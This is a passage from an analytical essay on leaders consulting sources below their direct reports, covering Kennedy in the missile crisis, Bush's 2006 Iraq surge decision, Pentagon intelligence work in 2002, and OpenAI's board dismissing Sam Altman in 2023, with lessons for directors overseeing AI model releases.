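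In Janis's view, the same people did better in 1962 because Kennedy had changed how they worked. Janis based much of his advice to other leaders on the missile crisis. He said they should avoid stating a preference at the start, split the group in two from time to time, and invite outside experts to challenge the members. He also wanted each member to discuss the question with trusted colleagues in their own department and report back what those colleagues said. That last proposal would give the leader some of the benefit of skip-level access without meeting any junior staff. Janis admitted that open argument could be slow and cause resentment, and that outside groups could leak.

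His theory fits some of the tapes well. On 18 October Bundy argued directly to Kennedy for taking no action, when almost everyone else wanted to act. But the psychologist Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that records released since Janis wrote make the Bay of Pigs look more like a political calculation by Kennedy. Kennedy had attacked the Republicans as weak on Cuba and did not want to cancel a plan he had inherited from them. If Kramer is right, hearing from Esterline and Hawkins might not have stopped him.

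The improvement also did not last. Beckner (2012), in *Decision-Making during National Security Crisis*, compared the two Cuban crises with the decisions that drew the United States into Vietnam, where much the same group returned to poor decision-making. Beckner found more signs of groupthink in the cases with worse processes, but this is partly true by definition, since Janis's signs include a poor search for information and a failure to consider alternatives. The comparison still suggests that a leader's good habits in one crisis can disappear in the next unless someone makes them a rule.

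Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, raised a more basic objection after listening to the tapes for *Averting 'The Final Failure'* (2003). He found that Kennedy repeatedly steered the discussion away from war. On 27 October most of the advisers opposed trading away the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, but Kennedy kept returning to the idea. He had already suggested on 18 October that this was the only offer that would give Khrushchev a way out. On this reading, Kennedy was cautious before specialists advised him, and they gave him facts and arguments with which to resist the people urging an attack.

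Kennedy also settled the most delicate part of the bargain, the secret promise about the Jupiters, in private with eight advisers on the evening of 27 October. They did not tell the rest of ExComm, including Taylor, McCone and Vice-President Lyndon Johnson. The secrecy probably made the bargain easier for Khrushchev and Kennedy to keep. But it meant a small group made a crucial decision without hearing from people who would have objected, which is just what Janis warned against.

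Acheson thought that none of this explained the result, and in a 1969 article for Esquire he put Kennedy's success down to "plain dumb luck". He was not neutral, since Kennedy had rejected his advice, but later evidence tends to support his view. On 20 October McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000. There were about 42,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that could have destroyed an invading force. On 27 October Soviet officers shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval. Kennedy could not have learned about the short-range warheads by questioning analysts in Washington, because none of them knew.

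### What a president can do that a director cannot

A single success cannot show how often direct contact works. People study October 1962 because it ended well, and Kennedy had also changed in other ways since 1961, with eighteen more months in office and much less faith in confident generals. The case is better evidence of what particular exchanges did. Graybeal's answer gave the advisers time, Sweeney enlarged the backup plan, and Thompson talked Kennedy out of a mistaken belief about Khrushchev. The eminent outsiders had less traceable effect.

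Kennedy could also act on what he heard in ways that few overseers can. He could call any general or analyst to his office within a day. When gaps remained in the photographs, McNamara suggested that he authorise as many flights as it took to cover the island. A part-time director who hears that a test is inconclusive has to persuade the board or the chief executive to order another. Kennedy made the decision himself, while most directors hear about a release after the executives have decided.

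Sweeney did not have to choose between his president and his superiors, because both had authority over him and Taylor was sitting beside him. A researcher who contradicts a chief executive in front of a director is in a weaker position. Because Kennedy did not go around Sweeney's superiors, the 1962 case is also poor evidence on whether going around managers damages their authority. President Bush's consultations in 2006 are a more direct test.

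The arrangement of 16 October is the easiest part for a board to copy. Before a release decision, the person who ran the most important test could sit beside the chief executive while directors asked them both what the results meant. This would need no back channel and might take an hour. It would work well for a researcher like Graybeal, who had no disagreement with his superiors. But Esterline and Hawkins, who had told Bissell privately that his plan would fail, might well have kept quiet if Kennedy had questioned them in front of Bissell.

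## Did going around commanders harm their authority in 2006?

In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced that he was sending about 30,000 more troops to Iraq, in what became known as the surge. General George Casey, his commander there, had recommended far fewer, and the Joint Chiefs had not wanted any increase. Bush had decided with help from White House aides, academics and a retired general with no place in the chain of command. Two of the officers Bush went around later criticized the retired general's involvement to him in person.

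### What Bush heard from Baghdad

Casey's plan was to train Iraqi soldiers to take over the war while most American troops stayed in large bases, away from Iraqi neighbourhoods. In early 2006 Bush thought the plan was working. The journalist Fred Barnes, who interviewed Bush for the Washington Examiner's *How Bush Decided on the Surge*, wrote that news tended to become more optimistic as it travelled up the military hierarchy to the White House. Barnes thought Bush would have been less hopeful if he had talked to captains, majors and colonels in Iraq. On 22 February bombers destroyed the dome of a Shia shrine in Samarra, and that spring Shia death squads killed thousands of Sunnis.

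By the summer Bush was also getting a secret daily report from Meghan O'Sullivan, who handled Iraq on the National Security Council staff. On 20 July she quoted an intelligence assessment that the violence was "now self-sustaining", according to Small Wars Journal's *The War Within (Updated)* (2008), which collects the openings of newspaper articles by Bob Woodward. Casey was insisting that Iraq would be mostly stable within a year. Bush publicly said he relied on Casey's judgment, but he began asking O'Sullivan what she was hearing from people in Baghdad.

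Some of the bad news was public. Jacqueline Hazelton points out in Lebovic, Hazelton and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XXII-7*, a set of reviews of a book of interviews about the surge, that American newspapers had reported sectarian killings in 2005. Bush may have misunderstood something more basic, the mission of his own troops. Jack Keane, the retired general who became his most influential outside adviser, said in Frontline's *Gen. Jack Keane (Ret.)* that Bush had talked of victory for three years, although his troops had no orders to defeat the insurgents and were instead training Iraqis to do it later. Keane wasn't sure that Bush had ever understood this.

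If Keane was right, the president and his generals could misunderstand each other without anyone hiding anything. The same could happen to a director who hears that a model has "passed its safety tests." The director might assume that the testers were trying to prove the model dangerous, when their instructions were to check that it was no worse than the last one. The director could quickly clear this up by asking a tester what the instructions were.

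### From Camp David to the autumn reviews

In mid-June White House staff brought four outside experts to Camp David, the presidential retreat, to speak to Bush and his war cabinet. Frederick Kagan, a military historian, wanted more troops and had a plan for securing Baghdad. Michael Vickers, a former Green Beret and CIA officer, explained how to win with fewer. Robert Kaplan, a writer on military affairs, described past campaigns against insurgents without taking a side on troop numbers. Eliot Cohen, whose book on wartime leaders Bush had read, said leaders should hold their generals accountable for results.

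The panel members disagreed about troops, as George's multiple advocacy requires, but their range of views was limited. Peter Feaver, a political scientist on the National Security Council staff, conceived and arranged the meeting, according to Rao (2011), *Peter Feaver News Timeline*, a chronology for an oral-history project. The chronology describes the four as "sympathetic war critics" who could tell the president how to run the war better, a description that would not have fitted an advocate of leaving Iraq.

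The meeting changed nothing at first. After the first day, Bush flew secretly to Baghdad for the inauguration of a new Iraqi government and rejoined his advisers by video. American forces had just killed the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq, and officials were briefly hopeful. Casey then tried twice to secure Baghdad with the troops he had. Both attempts failed because many Iraqi units never arrived and others would not stay.

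In the autumn several groups in Washington began separate reviews. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, had O'Sullivan start one in September. In October another of his staff, William Luti, wrote a paper recommending a surge. Hadley gave it to General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but reportedly did not tell O'Sullivan about it. Pace had also gone below his usual advisers and assembled a "council of colonels", who reported directly to him and the other chiefs every Friday, according to the White House's *Afterword* (2008), a reply to Woodward's book on the surge. So the military leaders were using skip-level access while the White House was going around them.

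Visits to the field produced some of the most useful information. Hadley's deputy, J. D. Crouch, spent time with American units in Iraq that autumn. In Anbar, a province west of Baghdad, he found that Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaida, and officers told him they could control the whole province if they had more troops. The White House did not at first know whether the army had any troops to send. Lebovic and colleagues report that officials found out only through "backchannel sleuthing", because the military resisted sending more. This is good evidence that going through commanders would have failed, because Bush could not have chosen a surge without knowing that the troops existed, and the people who knew had a reason not to volunteer it.

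### Keane and the December meetings

Keane had retired as the army's second most senior officer. He sat on the Defense Policy Board, which gives the defence secretary outside advice. On 19 September he told the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the strategy was failing, and he later told Pace the same. He proposed sending five to eight more brigades, army units of several thousand soldiers each, to live in Baghdad's neighbourhoods and protect residents. He also urged Rumsfeld to replace Casey, according to The Washington Times (2008). Rumsfeld was not persuaded.

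Keane had therefore begun with the people responsible for the war. He later said that Pace and Vice-President Dick Cheney had recommended that Bush hear from him directly, according to Woodward's *'You're Not Accountable, Jack'* (2008). But he was also working in private. The journalist Thomas Ricks, quoted in emptywheel's *The Surge's Virgin Birth* (2009), reported that Keane spoke by phone almost daily with General Raymond Odierno, who wanted more troops although Casey, his immediate superior, did not. The dates are uncertain, because Ricks placed the campaign in the autumn, but emptywheel points out that Odierno did not return to Iraq until December.

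On 11 December Bush invited outside experts to the Oval Office. There were five, according to the Washington Examiner. Keane made the case for a surge, and two other retired generals, Wayne Downing and Barry McCaffrey, opposed it. Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, criticised the gradual withdrawal that a bipartisan commission had just recommended. Cohen told Bush to talk to younger officers as well as generals. Rao gives a different list, which includes Kagan but not Downing or McCaffrey, and says everyone on it argued for a surge. Keane remembered five advisers and said Bush had been supportive of people with differing views, which fits the Examiner's account better.

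Keane and Kagan spent about an hour that afternoon going through the details with Cheney. That evening, one of Cheney's advisers phoned Keane to say that the meeting with Bush had been decisive.

Two days later Bush went to the Pentagon to see the Joint Chiefs. General Peter Schoomaker, the head of the army, said that repeated tours in Iraq and Afghanistan were wearing out his soldiers. Bush replied that losing the war would strain them more. The chiefs also complained that civilian agencies were doing too little, and they doubted that Iraqi forces would do their part or treat Sunnis fairly. Bush promised a larger army and Marine Corps, more civilians, and public commitments from Iraq's prime minister. The chiefs left unsatisfied, but Pace told Hadley that the new strategy had dealt with their reservations and that he was now comfortable with it.

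Casey then proposed one or two extra brigades. O'Sullivan asked General David Petraeus whether that was enough. Petraeus had overseen a new army manual on fighting insurgents. He had no authority over Iraq at the time, though Bush would soon choose him to replace Casey. He said it was not enough, and O'Sullivan passed his answer on to Crouch and Hadley. Petraeus wanted at least five brigades, and Bush agreed to send them. The Pentagon estimated that five brigades would be 20,000 to 30,000 troops, which implies 4,000 to 12,000 for Casey's proposal.

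Bush's sources for the higher number were not very independent of one another. Keane had been Petraeus's mentor and was in regular contact with Odierno, and Kagan's plan had drawn on officers in Keane's network. All four may have been right, and Petraeus had studied the problem for himself. But a president who counted their views as four separate opinions would have been too confident. A director who hears the same worry from four researchers should likewise find out whether they reached it independently.

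### Feaver's two camps

In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) later used the decision to test two theories about how far leaders should defer to the military in war. He calls the two sides professional supremacists and civilian supremacists. Professional supremacists, who are close to Huntington, worry most that civilians will micromanage a war and deny the military an adequate voice. Civilian supremacists, such as Cohen, worry most that civilians will fail to direct the war when officers disagree with them.

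Bush decided on the surge himself, but he gave the chiefs a hearing and answered some of their objections before announcing it. Feaver calls this a hybrid approach. He argues that there would have been no surge if Bush had deferred to his commanders, who advised against it. If Bush had simply overruled them, Feaver argues, the generals might have revolted and the surge could have lost what political support it had.

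The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, but the second half depends on what the generals would have done, which nobody can know. Woodward reported that in late November Pace faced a potential revolt by the other chiefs, who thought the White House was ignoring them. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and would have welcomed a public protest from a serving chief. But a revolt might also have led only to one resignation and a week of bad press.

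Feaver knew the process well but was not a neutral observer, because his part in it gave him strong reason to think it had been a good one. He worked for Hadley from 2005 to 2007, arranged the June panel and sat on the review team in November. His article relies partly on anonymous interviews with key participants. He later helped to interview O'Sullivan for the oral-history project on the surge, according to the SMU Center for Presidential History's *Meghan O'Sullivan*.

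Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, interprets such behaviour less generously, treating the surge as one of several episodes in which leaders tried to avoid the political penalty for seeming to go against the military. On this view, Bush visited the Pentagon partly for appearances. Feaver's account is largely compatible with this, since he feared that the surge would lose political support. But the visit was not only for show, because it got the chiefs a larger army.

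### What it cost the commanders

Woodward concluded that the White House had marginalised the military in 2006. The White House responded by citing pages from his own book. Hadley had told Pace by October that his staff favoured a surge. Casey heard about the idea in mid-November and discussed it with the chiefs on 22 November. Pace presented the military's objections to Bush four days later and said afterwards that he had left happy because he had been able to give his views. A press office chose these excerpts, but they show that the commanders knew about the proposal and could argue against it before Bush announced anything.

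The complaints recorded in detail date from 2007, after Bush had made Petraeus the commander in Iraq and Casey the army's chief of staff. Keane kept visiting Petraeus in Baghdad and reporting to Cheney, and sometimes to Bush. That summer, Casey met Keane by chance at a military hospital and told him that the chiefs thought he was taking too prominent a role in advocating a policy for which he was not accountable. Keane answered that he was a member of an official advisory board and was only trying to help Petraeus.

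Casey's objection is serious. The chiefs had to find the troops and would have had to answer for an exhausted army, while Keane could have returned to private life if the surge had failed. Similarly, a former safety researcher who advises a board to delay a model will not have to explain the delay to customers, even if the advice is excellent.

In September 2007 Keane told Cheney and Bush that Petraeus's superiors were pressing him to withdraw troops faster. Bush gave Keane a message for Petraeus, which Keane wrote down and later read aloud to him. In it, Bush promised Petraeus as many troops as he needed for as long as he needed them, and said the chiefs' worries about the strain on the forces were the president's concern, not Petraeus's. Neither Hadley nor Robert Gates, who had replaced Rumsfeld as defence secretary, knew about the message. Petraeus replied that he wished Bush would tell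 the Pentagon and Central Command, the headquarters above him. The private message had reassured him but did not change the instructions he got from the officers he dealt with every day.

Admiral Michael Mullen, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that autumn, told Keane to stop going to Iraq. He said Keane had diminished the chairman's office because Americans could no longer tell who was in charge of the military. When Keane could not get clearance for his next trip, he called Cheney's staff. Cheney and Bush each sent Gates a note, and Gates's office let the visits continue. A general on Mullen's staff, who had to handle the White House's request, called it "really bizarre".

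In March 2008 the head of Central Command resigned, and Keane emailed Gates's office to suggest that Petraeus succeed him and that Odierno take over in Iraq. In April he told Gates that the next administration would face consequences if it overrode those two. Gates announced both appointments later that month. Woodward notes that Gates already thought Petraeus the natural choice, so Keane's advice may have made no difference. But Keane had moved from criticising a strategy to recommending commanders, partly to make the policy harder for the next elected president to reverse.

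Some of this damage would have happened anyway. Casey lost his command because his strategy was failing, and Bush could have replaced him without speaking to Keane. Mullen, by contrast, gave an instruction that a chairman might reasonably expect to stand, and Keane, a retired general, had it reversed with a phone call. Mullen's own staff saw it happen. Opponents of skip-level access predict this kind of damage, although here an outsider caused it, not a subordinate.

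There is less sign that bypassed managers withheld information, the other harm they predict. The chiefs kept arguing with Bush and Petraeus about troop numbers. In March 2008 the Los Angeles Times, in *It's a Pentagon divided*, attributed the disagreement partly to their different duties, since Petraeus had to win one war and the chiefs had to keep the forces ready for others. That made a private channel to Petraeus's side risky, because Keane had no duty to present the chiefs' case fairly. Owens, in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, thinks the real damage was done by the chiefs to the president's authority. He accuses them of resisting the surge and then working to undermine Bush after he had decided on it. If Owens is right, Bush had a good reason to encourage Petraeus, but he could have done it with Gates present.

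### Did the experts inform Bush or support him?

Bush told Barnes that by early November he had been thinking about sending more troops. On 5 November he interviewed Gates for the job of defence secretary and learned that Gates also favoured a surge. By the Washington Examiner's account, Bush was "quietly but solidly pro-surge" before the formal review began. Woodward wrote that Hadley realised in early December that Bush would choose a surge. If so, the meeting of 11 December cannot have been decisive, whatever Cheney's adviser told Keane. According to Roll Call's *An Insider Portrait of the Surge's Rogue Backers*, one former general who attended told Ricks that he knew the "fix was in" when he saw Cheney take Keane aside afterwards.

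Bush's account needs some caution because he gave it about a year after the surge began, when violence had fallen and he had reason to present himself as sure from the start. Lebovic and colleagues describe aides who had to overcome Bush's hesitation, but wonder whether those aides were taking their cues from him. Advisers who spend every day with a president will notice what he wants to hear, and he may then mistake their agreement for independent support.

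Still, Bush heard plenty of opposition, so this was not selective sourcing in the ordinary sense. Casey, the chiefs, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and the bipartisan commission all argued against a large surge. Bush had reasons for discounting some of them. When State Department officials proposed pulling troops out of Baghdad and letting the two sides fight, he replied that political reconciliation was impossible while the capital was burning. He was less open to argument about the goal. He had ruled out anything that looked like defeat, and he kept looking until he found people who could tell him how to win.

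The experts probably had more influence on the size and shape of the surge than on whether to have one. Bush seems to have wanted more troops before he had heard much from Keane, but without Petraeus he might well have accepted Casey's one or two brigades. Keane explained how soldiers could secure the mixed neighbourhoods of central Baghdad, home to 1.8 million people, without first controlling the whole city of 6 million. Crouch's visit helped persuade Bush to reinforce Anbar at the same time. General Sweeney had a similar effect on Kennedy's plans in 1962.

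Overseers can check for this if, before consulting anyone, they write down what they expect to decide and what would change their minds. Bush had no such record, so even he may not know how much the December meeting mattered.

### Did the surge work?

American military deaths in Iraq fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 that December, and Iraqi civilian deaths also fell steeply. Supporters of the surge credited it for these declines. Woodward thought three other developments had mattered at least as much: secret new methods of finding and killing insurgent leaders, the Sunni tribes switching sides, and a ceasefire that the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr declared in August 2007. Hadley replied that the surge had made all three effective.

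*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) compared these explanations with declassified data on local violence and 70 interviews with people who had served with the coalition. It concluded that the surge and the Awakening (the tribes' change of sides) were both necessary. Former insurgents identified those who were still fighting, and American troops protected the informers from revenge. Biddle had been one of the experts in the Oval Office on 11 December, so he too had some stake in the answer, but the paper gives the surge only partial credit.

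Some researchers question how much the surge reduced violence. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, found in the military's own records that violence had generally peaked before the surge began. On 1 May 2007, Keane said that sectarian murders had fallen from 1,200 around January to between 400 and 500, although the last of the extra troops would not arrive until June. The first brigades could have had a very quick effect, or something else could already have been reducing the killings. Fawley (2026), in *Rethinking Command in Iraq*, argues from new evidence that Petraeus benefited from conditions Casey had created.

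The longer-term results were worse. The surge was meant to give Iraqi politicians time to reconcile, but they did not. Several years later the Islamic State took over much of northern and western Iraq. Hazelton was struck by how little the American officials had considered what Iraqi leaders wanted. The officials assumed that the Iraqi government could not stop the killing, and rarely asked whether some of its members gained from it. The outside experts do not seem to have corrected this. They knew a great deal about American brigades, which was also the subject insiders knew best.

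Even a complete success would have been weak evidence of how well Bush reached the decision. Suppose sound consultation leads to a good result 60 per cent of the time and careless consultation 40 per cent. Someone who thinks a leader is equally likely to have used either, and then sees one good result, should raise the probability of sound consultation only from 50 to 60 per cent. The tribes of Anbar had also begun to change sides before Bush announced anything. His staff deserve some credit for noticing this, but they did not cause it. The same consultations a year earlier might have led to the same plan and a much bloodier outcome.

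### The Pentagon's own analysts in 2002

In 2002, some of the same officials had gone around the intelligence agencies. Staff in the Pentagon's policy office, which Douglas Feith ran under Rumsfeld, thought the CIA and other agencies were too quick to dismiss links between Iraq and al-Qaida. They reviewed the intelligence themselves and prepared a briefing that described a much closer relationship than the agencies had.

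Feith's staff gave the briefing to Rumsfeld and then to the CIA's director, George Tenet. In September they gave it at the White House to Cheney's chief of staff and to Hadley, then the deputy national security adviser. One slide, which the staff left out when they briefed Tenet, criticised how the intelligence agencies were assessing the evidence. Tenet told senators in 2004 that he had only just learned of the White House meeting.

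In February 2007, a month after Bush announced the surge, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Pre-Iraqi War Activities of the Office of the Under Secretary* (2007) judged these activities legal and authorised but partly inappropriate. The policy office had given senior officials its own intelligence assessments without making clear how far they differed from the intelligence agencies' views. According to The Tech's *Pentagon Investigation Into Handling Of War Intelligence Criticizes Officials* (2007), the inspector general did not find that the officials had misled Congress.

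The Washington Times (2007) reported that Eric Edelman, who had succeeded Feith, rejected the criticism, arguing that Rumsfeld and his deputy had ordered the work and that it had broken no law or directive. Leaders do need some way to challenge their intelligence agencies, which were badly wrong that year about Iraq's weapons. But a leader can authorise a bad way of getting information. Bush also authorised Keane's contacts, so authorisation does not distinguish the two cases.

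Later investigations found no operational partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida. Nobody at the White House could have been sure of that in September 2002, just as nobody could have been sure in December 2006 that violence would fall. But in both years, officials could have asked whether the people being bypassed had seen the case against them. In 2006 the chiefs knew what the White House was considering and argued against it to Bush in person. In 2002 the CIA's director could not answer the slide about his agencies' work because he had not seen it.

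The disagreement was also much easier to see in 2006. Everyone in the Oval Office that December knew that Keane was contradicting the commanders. An official who heard the 2002 briefing could have taken it for a summary of what American intelligence believed, and would then have had no reason to call the CIA. Bush was also choosing between plans, which a president can do after hearing both sides argue. In 2002, the question was whether particular meetings had taken place and what they meant. Answering it meant judging how reliable each informant was, which was the intelligence agencies' job and not something policy staff normally did.

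By these standards, the message Keane carried to Petraeus in September 2007 was closer to the 2002 briefing than to the 2006 consultations. Gates and Hadley could not object to the promise because they had never heard of it. The chiefs kept pressing Petraeus for withdrawals without knowing that the president had told him he could ignore them.

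## How OpenAI's directors relied on inside sources in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The directors who voted to dismiss him had got much of their evidence from two of his executives, without going through him. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and most of those directors left.

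The public knows the details because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued the company and Altman over its turn towards profit. Lawyers questioned the people involved under oath, in depositions in 2025 and at a trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, both now run rival companies. But Sutskever also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He stood to lose a lot of money by damaging the company, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible.

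### What the directors say they were not told

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She saw screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern. Zilis works for one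 of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), but her account matches Toner's on this point.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who became directors later, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. So executives may not have thought of the release as something to tell the board. Even so, many employees must have known about it, and a director who talked with a few of them that month would probably have heard.

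In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner added that Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If so, the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Toner conceded that Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any one of these incidents.

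Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she had compared his account with that of Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that they differed. But she called the difference a "misalignment", which could mean a misunderstanding. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

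The directors also believed they had caught Altman in a deception themselves. In October 2023 he tried to have Toner removed from the board over a research paper she had co-written that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, citing unnamed people who knew the directors' thinking, reported that Altman told some directors McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley disputed this. An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations very differently.

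Altman may have had some basis for suggesting that other directors were against Toner, since Sutskever said in his deposition that he had supported removing her "at least at one point". But the directors could check the remark attributed to McCauley by asking her, without an informant, and that remark may have been the best-checked evidence they had.

The directors knew less about the staff. Some senior executives had brought complaints to the board, but one of Bloomberg's sources said employees approached directors warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. If this account, which reflects the directors' side, is accurate, they heard only from the few people who felt safe or angry enough to talk.

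### Two executives and a 52-page memo

Toner testified that Altman's removal began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever knew the company's research as well as anyone, and he and Jan Leike led its team on superhuman AI. He also had reasons to resent Altman. There had been friction between them, and OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities in October 2023. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

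After several discussions, the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions "disappear". On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He criticised Brockman in a second memo.

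Murati supplied most of the evidence. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots had come from her, and he thought they included a text exchange between Altman and Brockman. She also approached the board with concerns in the weeks before the dismissal, according to Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with directors had been "a significant factor" in the decision, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

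Both sources were executives, and Sutskever was also a director. The board had therefore bypassed the chief executive, but mostly by going to people one level below him, and it had hardly reached working-level staff. This mattered for the story about the safety board, because the people who reviewed models could have said whether they had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. When Sutskever put the story in his memo, he thought he knew whether the review had taken place, but in 2025 he said he did not know.

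OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever how he had checked what Murati told him. He had not asked Kwon about the conversation with Altman. The memo also contained a story that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had attributed it to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon either, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. He said it hadn't occurred to him, and that he "fully believed" Murati.

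The Y Combinator story had gone from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before any independent director read it. That path was almost as long as a safety finding's path to the board. In May 2024, Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder, publicly denied that it had fired Altman. He said its leaders had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Graham has long admired Altman, so his version may be too kind, but the directors would have wanted to know that another version existed.

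The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, including employees Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on this, and he did not remember discussing it with the other directors. He had little contact with Toner or McCauley before that autumn, so they may have talked to some of these people without his knowing.

The memo could still be right despite the poor checking. Parts of it were first-hand, such as Sutskever's complaint that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. When the lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no. He had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he now saw second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. Murati's later testimony makes it more likely that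 he had reported her accurately, but it doesn't add a second witness, which Kwon could have been.

### The revolt the directors did not foresee

The directors named Murati interim chief executive and gave the public almost no explanation. Within days, more than 750 of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless the board reversed its decision and resigned. Field points out that Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too.

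Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to cheer Altman's dismissal, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". The other directors seem to have been just as surprised. The board had trouble finding out what employees knew about Altman, and then it misjudged what nearly all of them would do after he was fired.

The directors also misjudged Murati. She had given them much of their case against Altman, but she testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times. Toner complained in her testimony that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team what part she had played. Both women may be describing the same misunderstanding. Murati called her concerns "completely management related", and in 2022 she had given Altman a written list of them. She may have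 wanted the directors to make him a better manager, while they heard grounds for dismissal. An overseer can avoid this by asking informants what they think should happen and whether they would defend that view in front of their colleagues.

The letter is not a reliable measure of how much staff trusted Altman. Many owned shares that would lose value if the company collapsed, Microsoft was offering them jobs, and their colleagues could see who had signed. Anyone afraid of Altman had a further reason to sign once he looked likely to return. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The two men could reach almost anyone in the company that weekend, while the independent directors had few people to call.

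Talking to a handful of employees beforehand would have given the directors some warning of how staff would react to losing Altman. Even if only half the staff would have objected strongly, the chance that six employees chosen at random would include no objectors is 0.5⁶, or less than 2 per cent. A director could not have asked about a dismissal without revealing the plan, but one who met staff regularly could have asked what would make them leave, and Altman's name would probably have come up.

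The directors' ignorance of how staff would react may also have affected what they tried next. On the weekend after the dismissal, they discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Most OpenAI researchers could have told the board how their colleagues would feel about working for their closest rival. Sutskever was very unhappy about the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

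### The case for Altman

Taylor became chair of the new board. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined. In December 2023 a special committee of that board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary of findings OpenAI published in March 2024.

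WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to address their concerns. It also found that their public statement had given their reasons accurately. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor said the review had found that they acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

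Toner and McCauley continued to criticize Altman, and in May 2024 they argued in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves. Business Insider reported that Taylor and Summers rejected the two former directors' account in a reply in the same magazine. They cited WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. At the trial two years later, Taylor again said that Altman had been forthright with him and the rest of the board, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

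WilmerHale's finding on safety can be reconciled with Toner's account, because a board can lose trust in its main source on safety without knowing of any particular danger. Toner said the board could no longer believe what Altman told it, including about safety processes. She did not say it had dismissed him over a dangerous model.

Taylor's own experience carries more weight because it is first-hand. But it began after a board had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, which gave Altman every reason to be careful with the next board. Murati, who stayed until 2024, testified that some problems had persisted after Altman returned. According to Robertson and colleagues' summary, she complained that he made decisions slowly, avoided controversial ones and told people what they wanted to hear.

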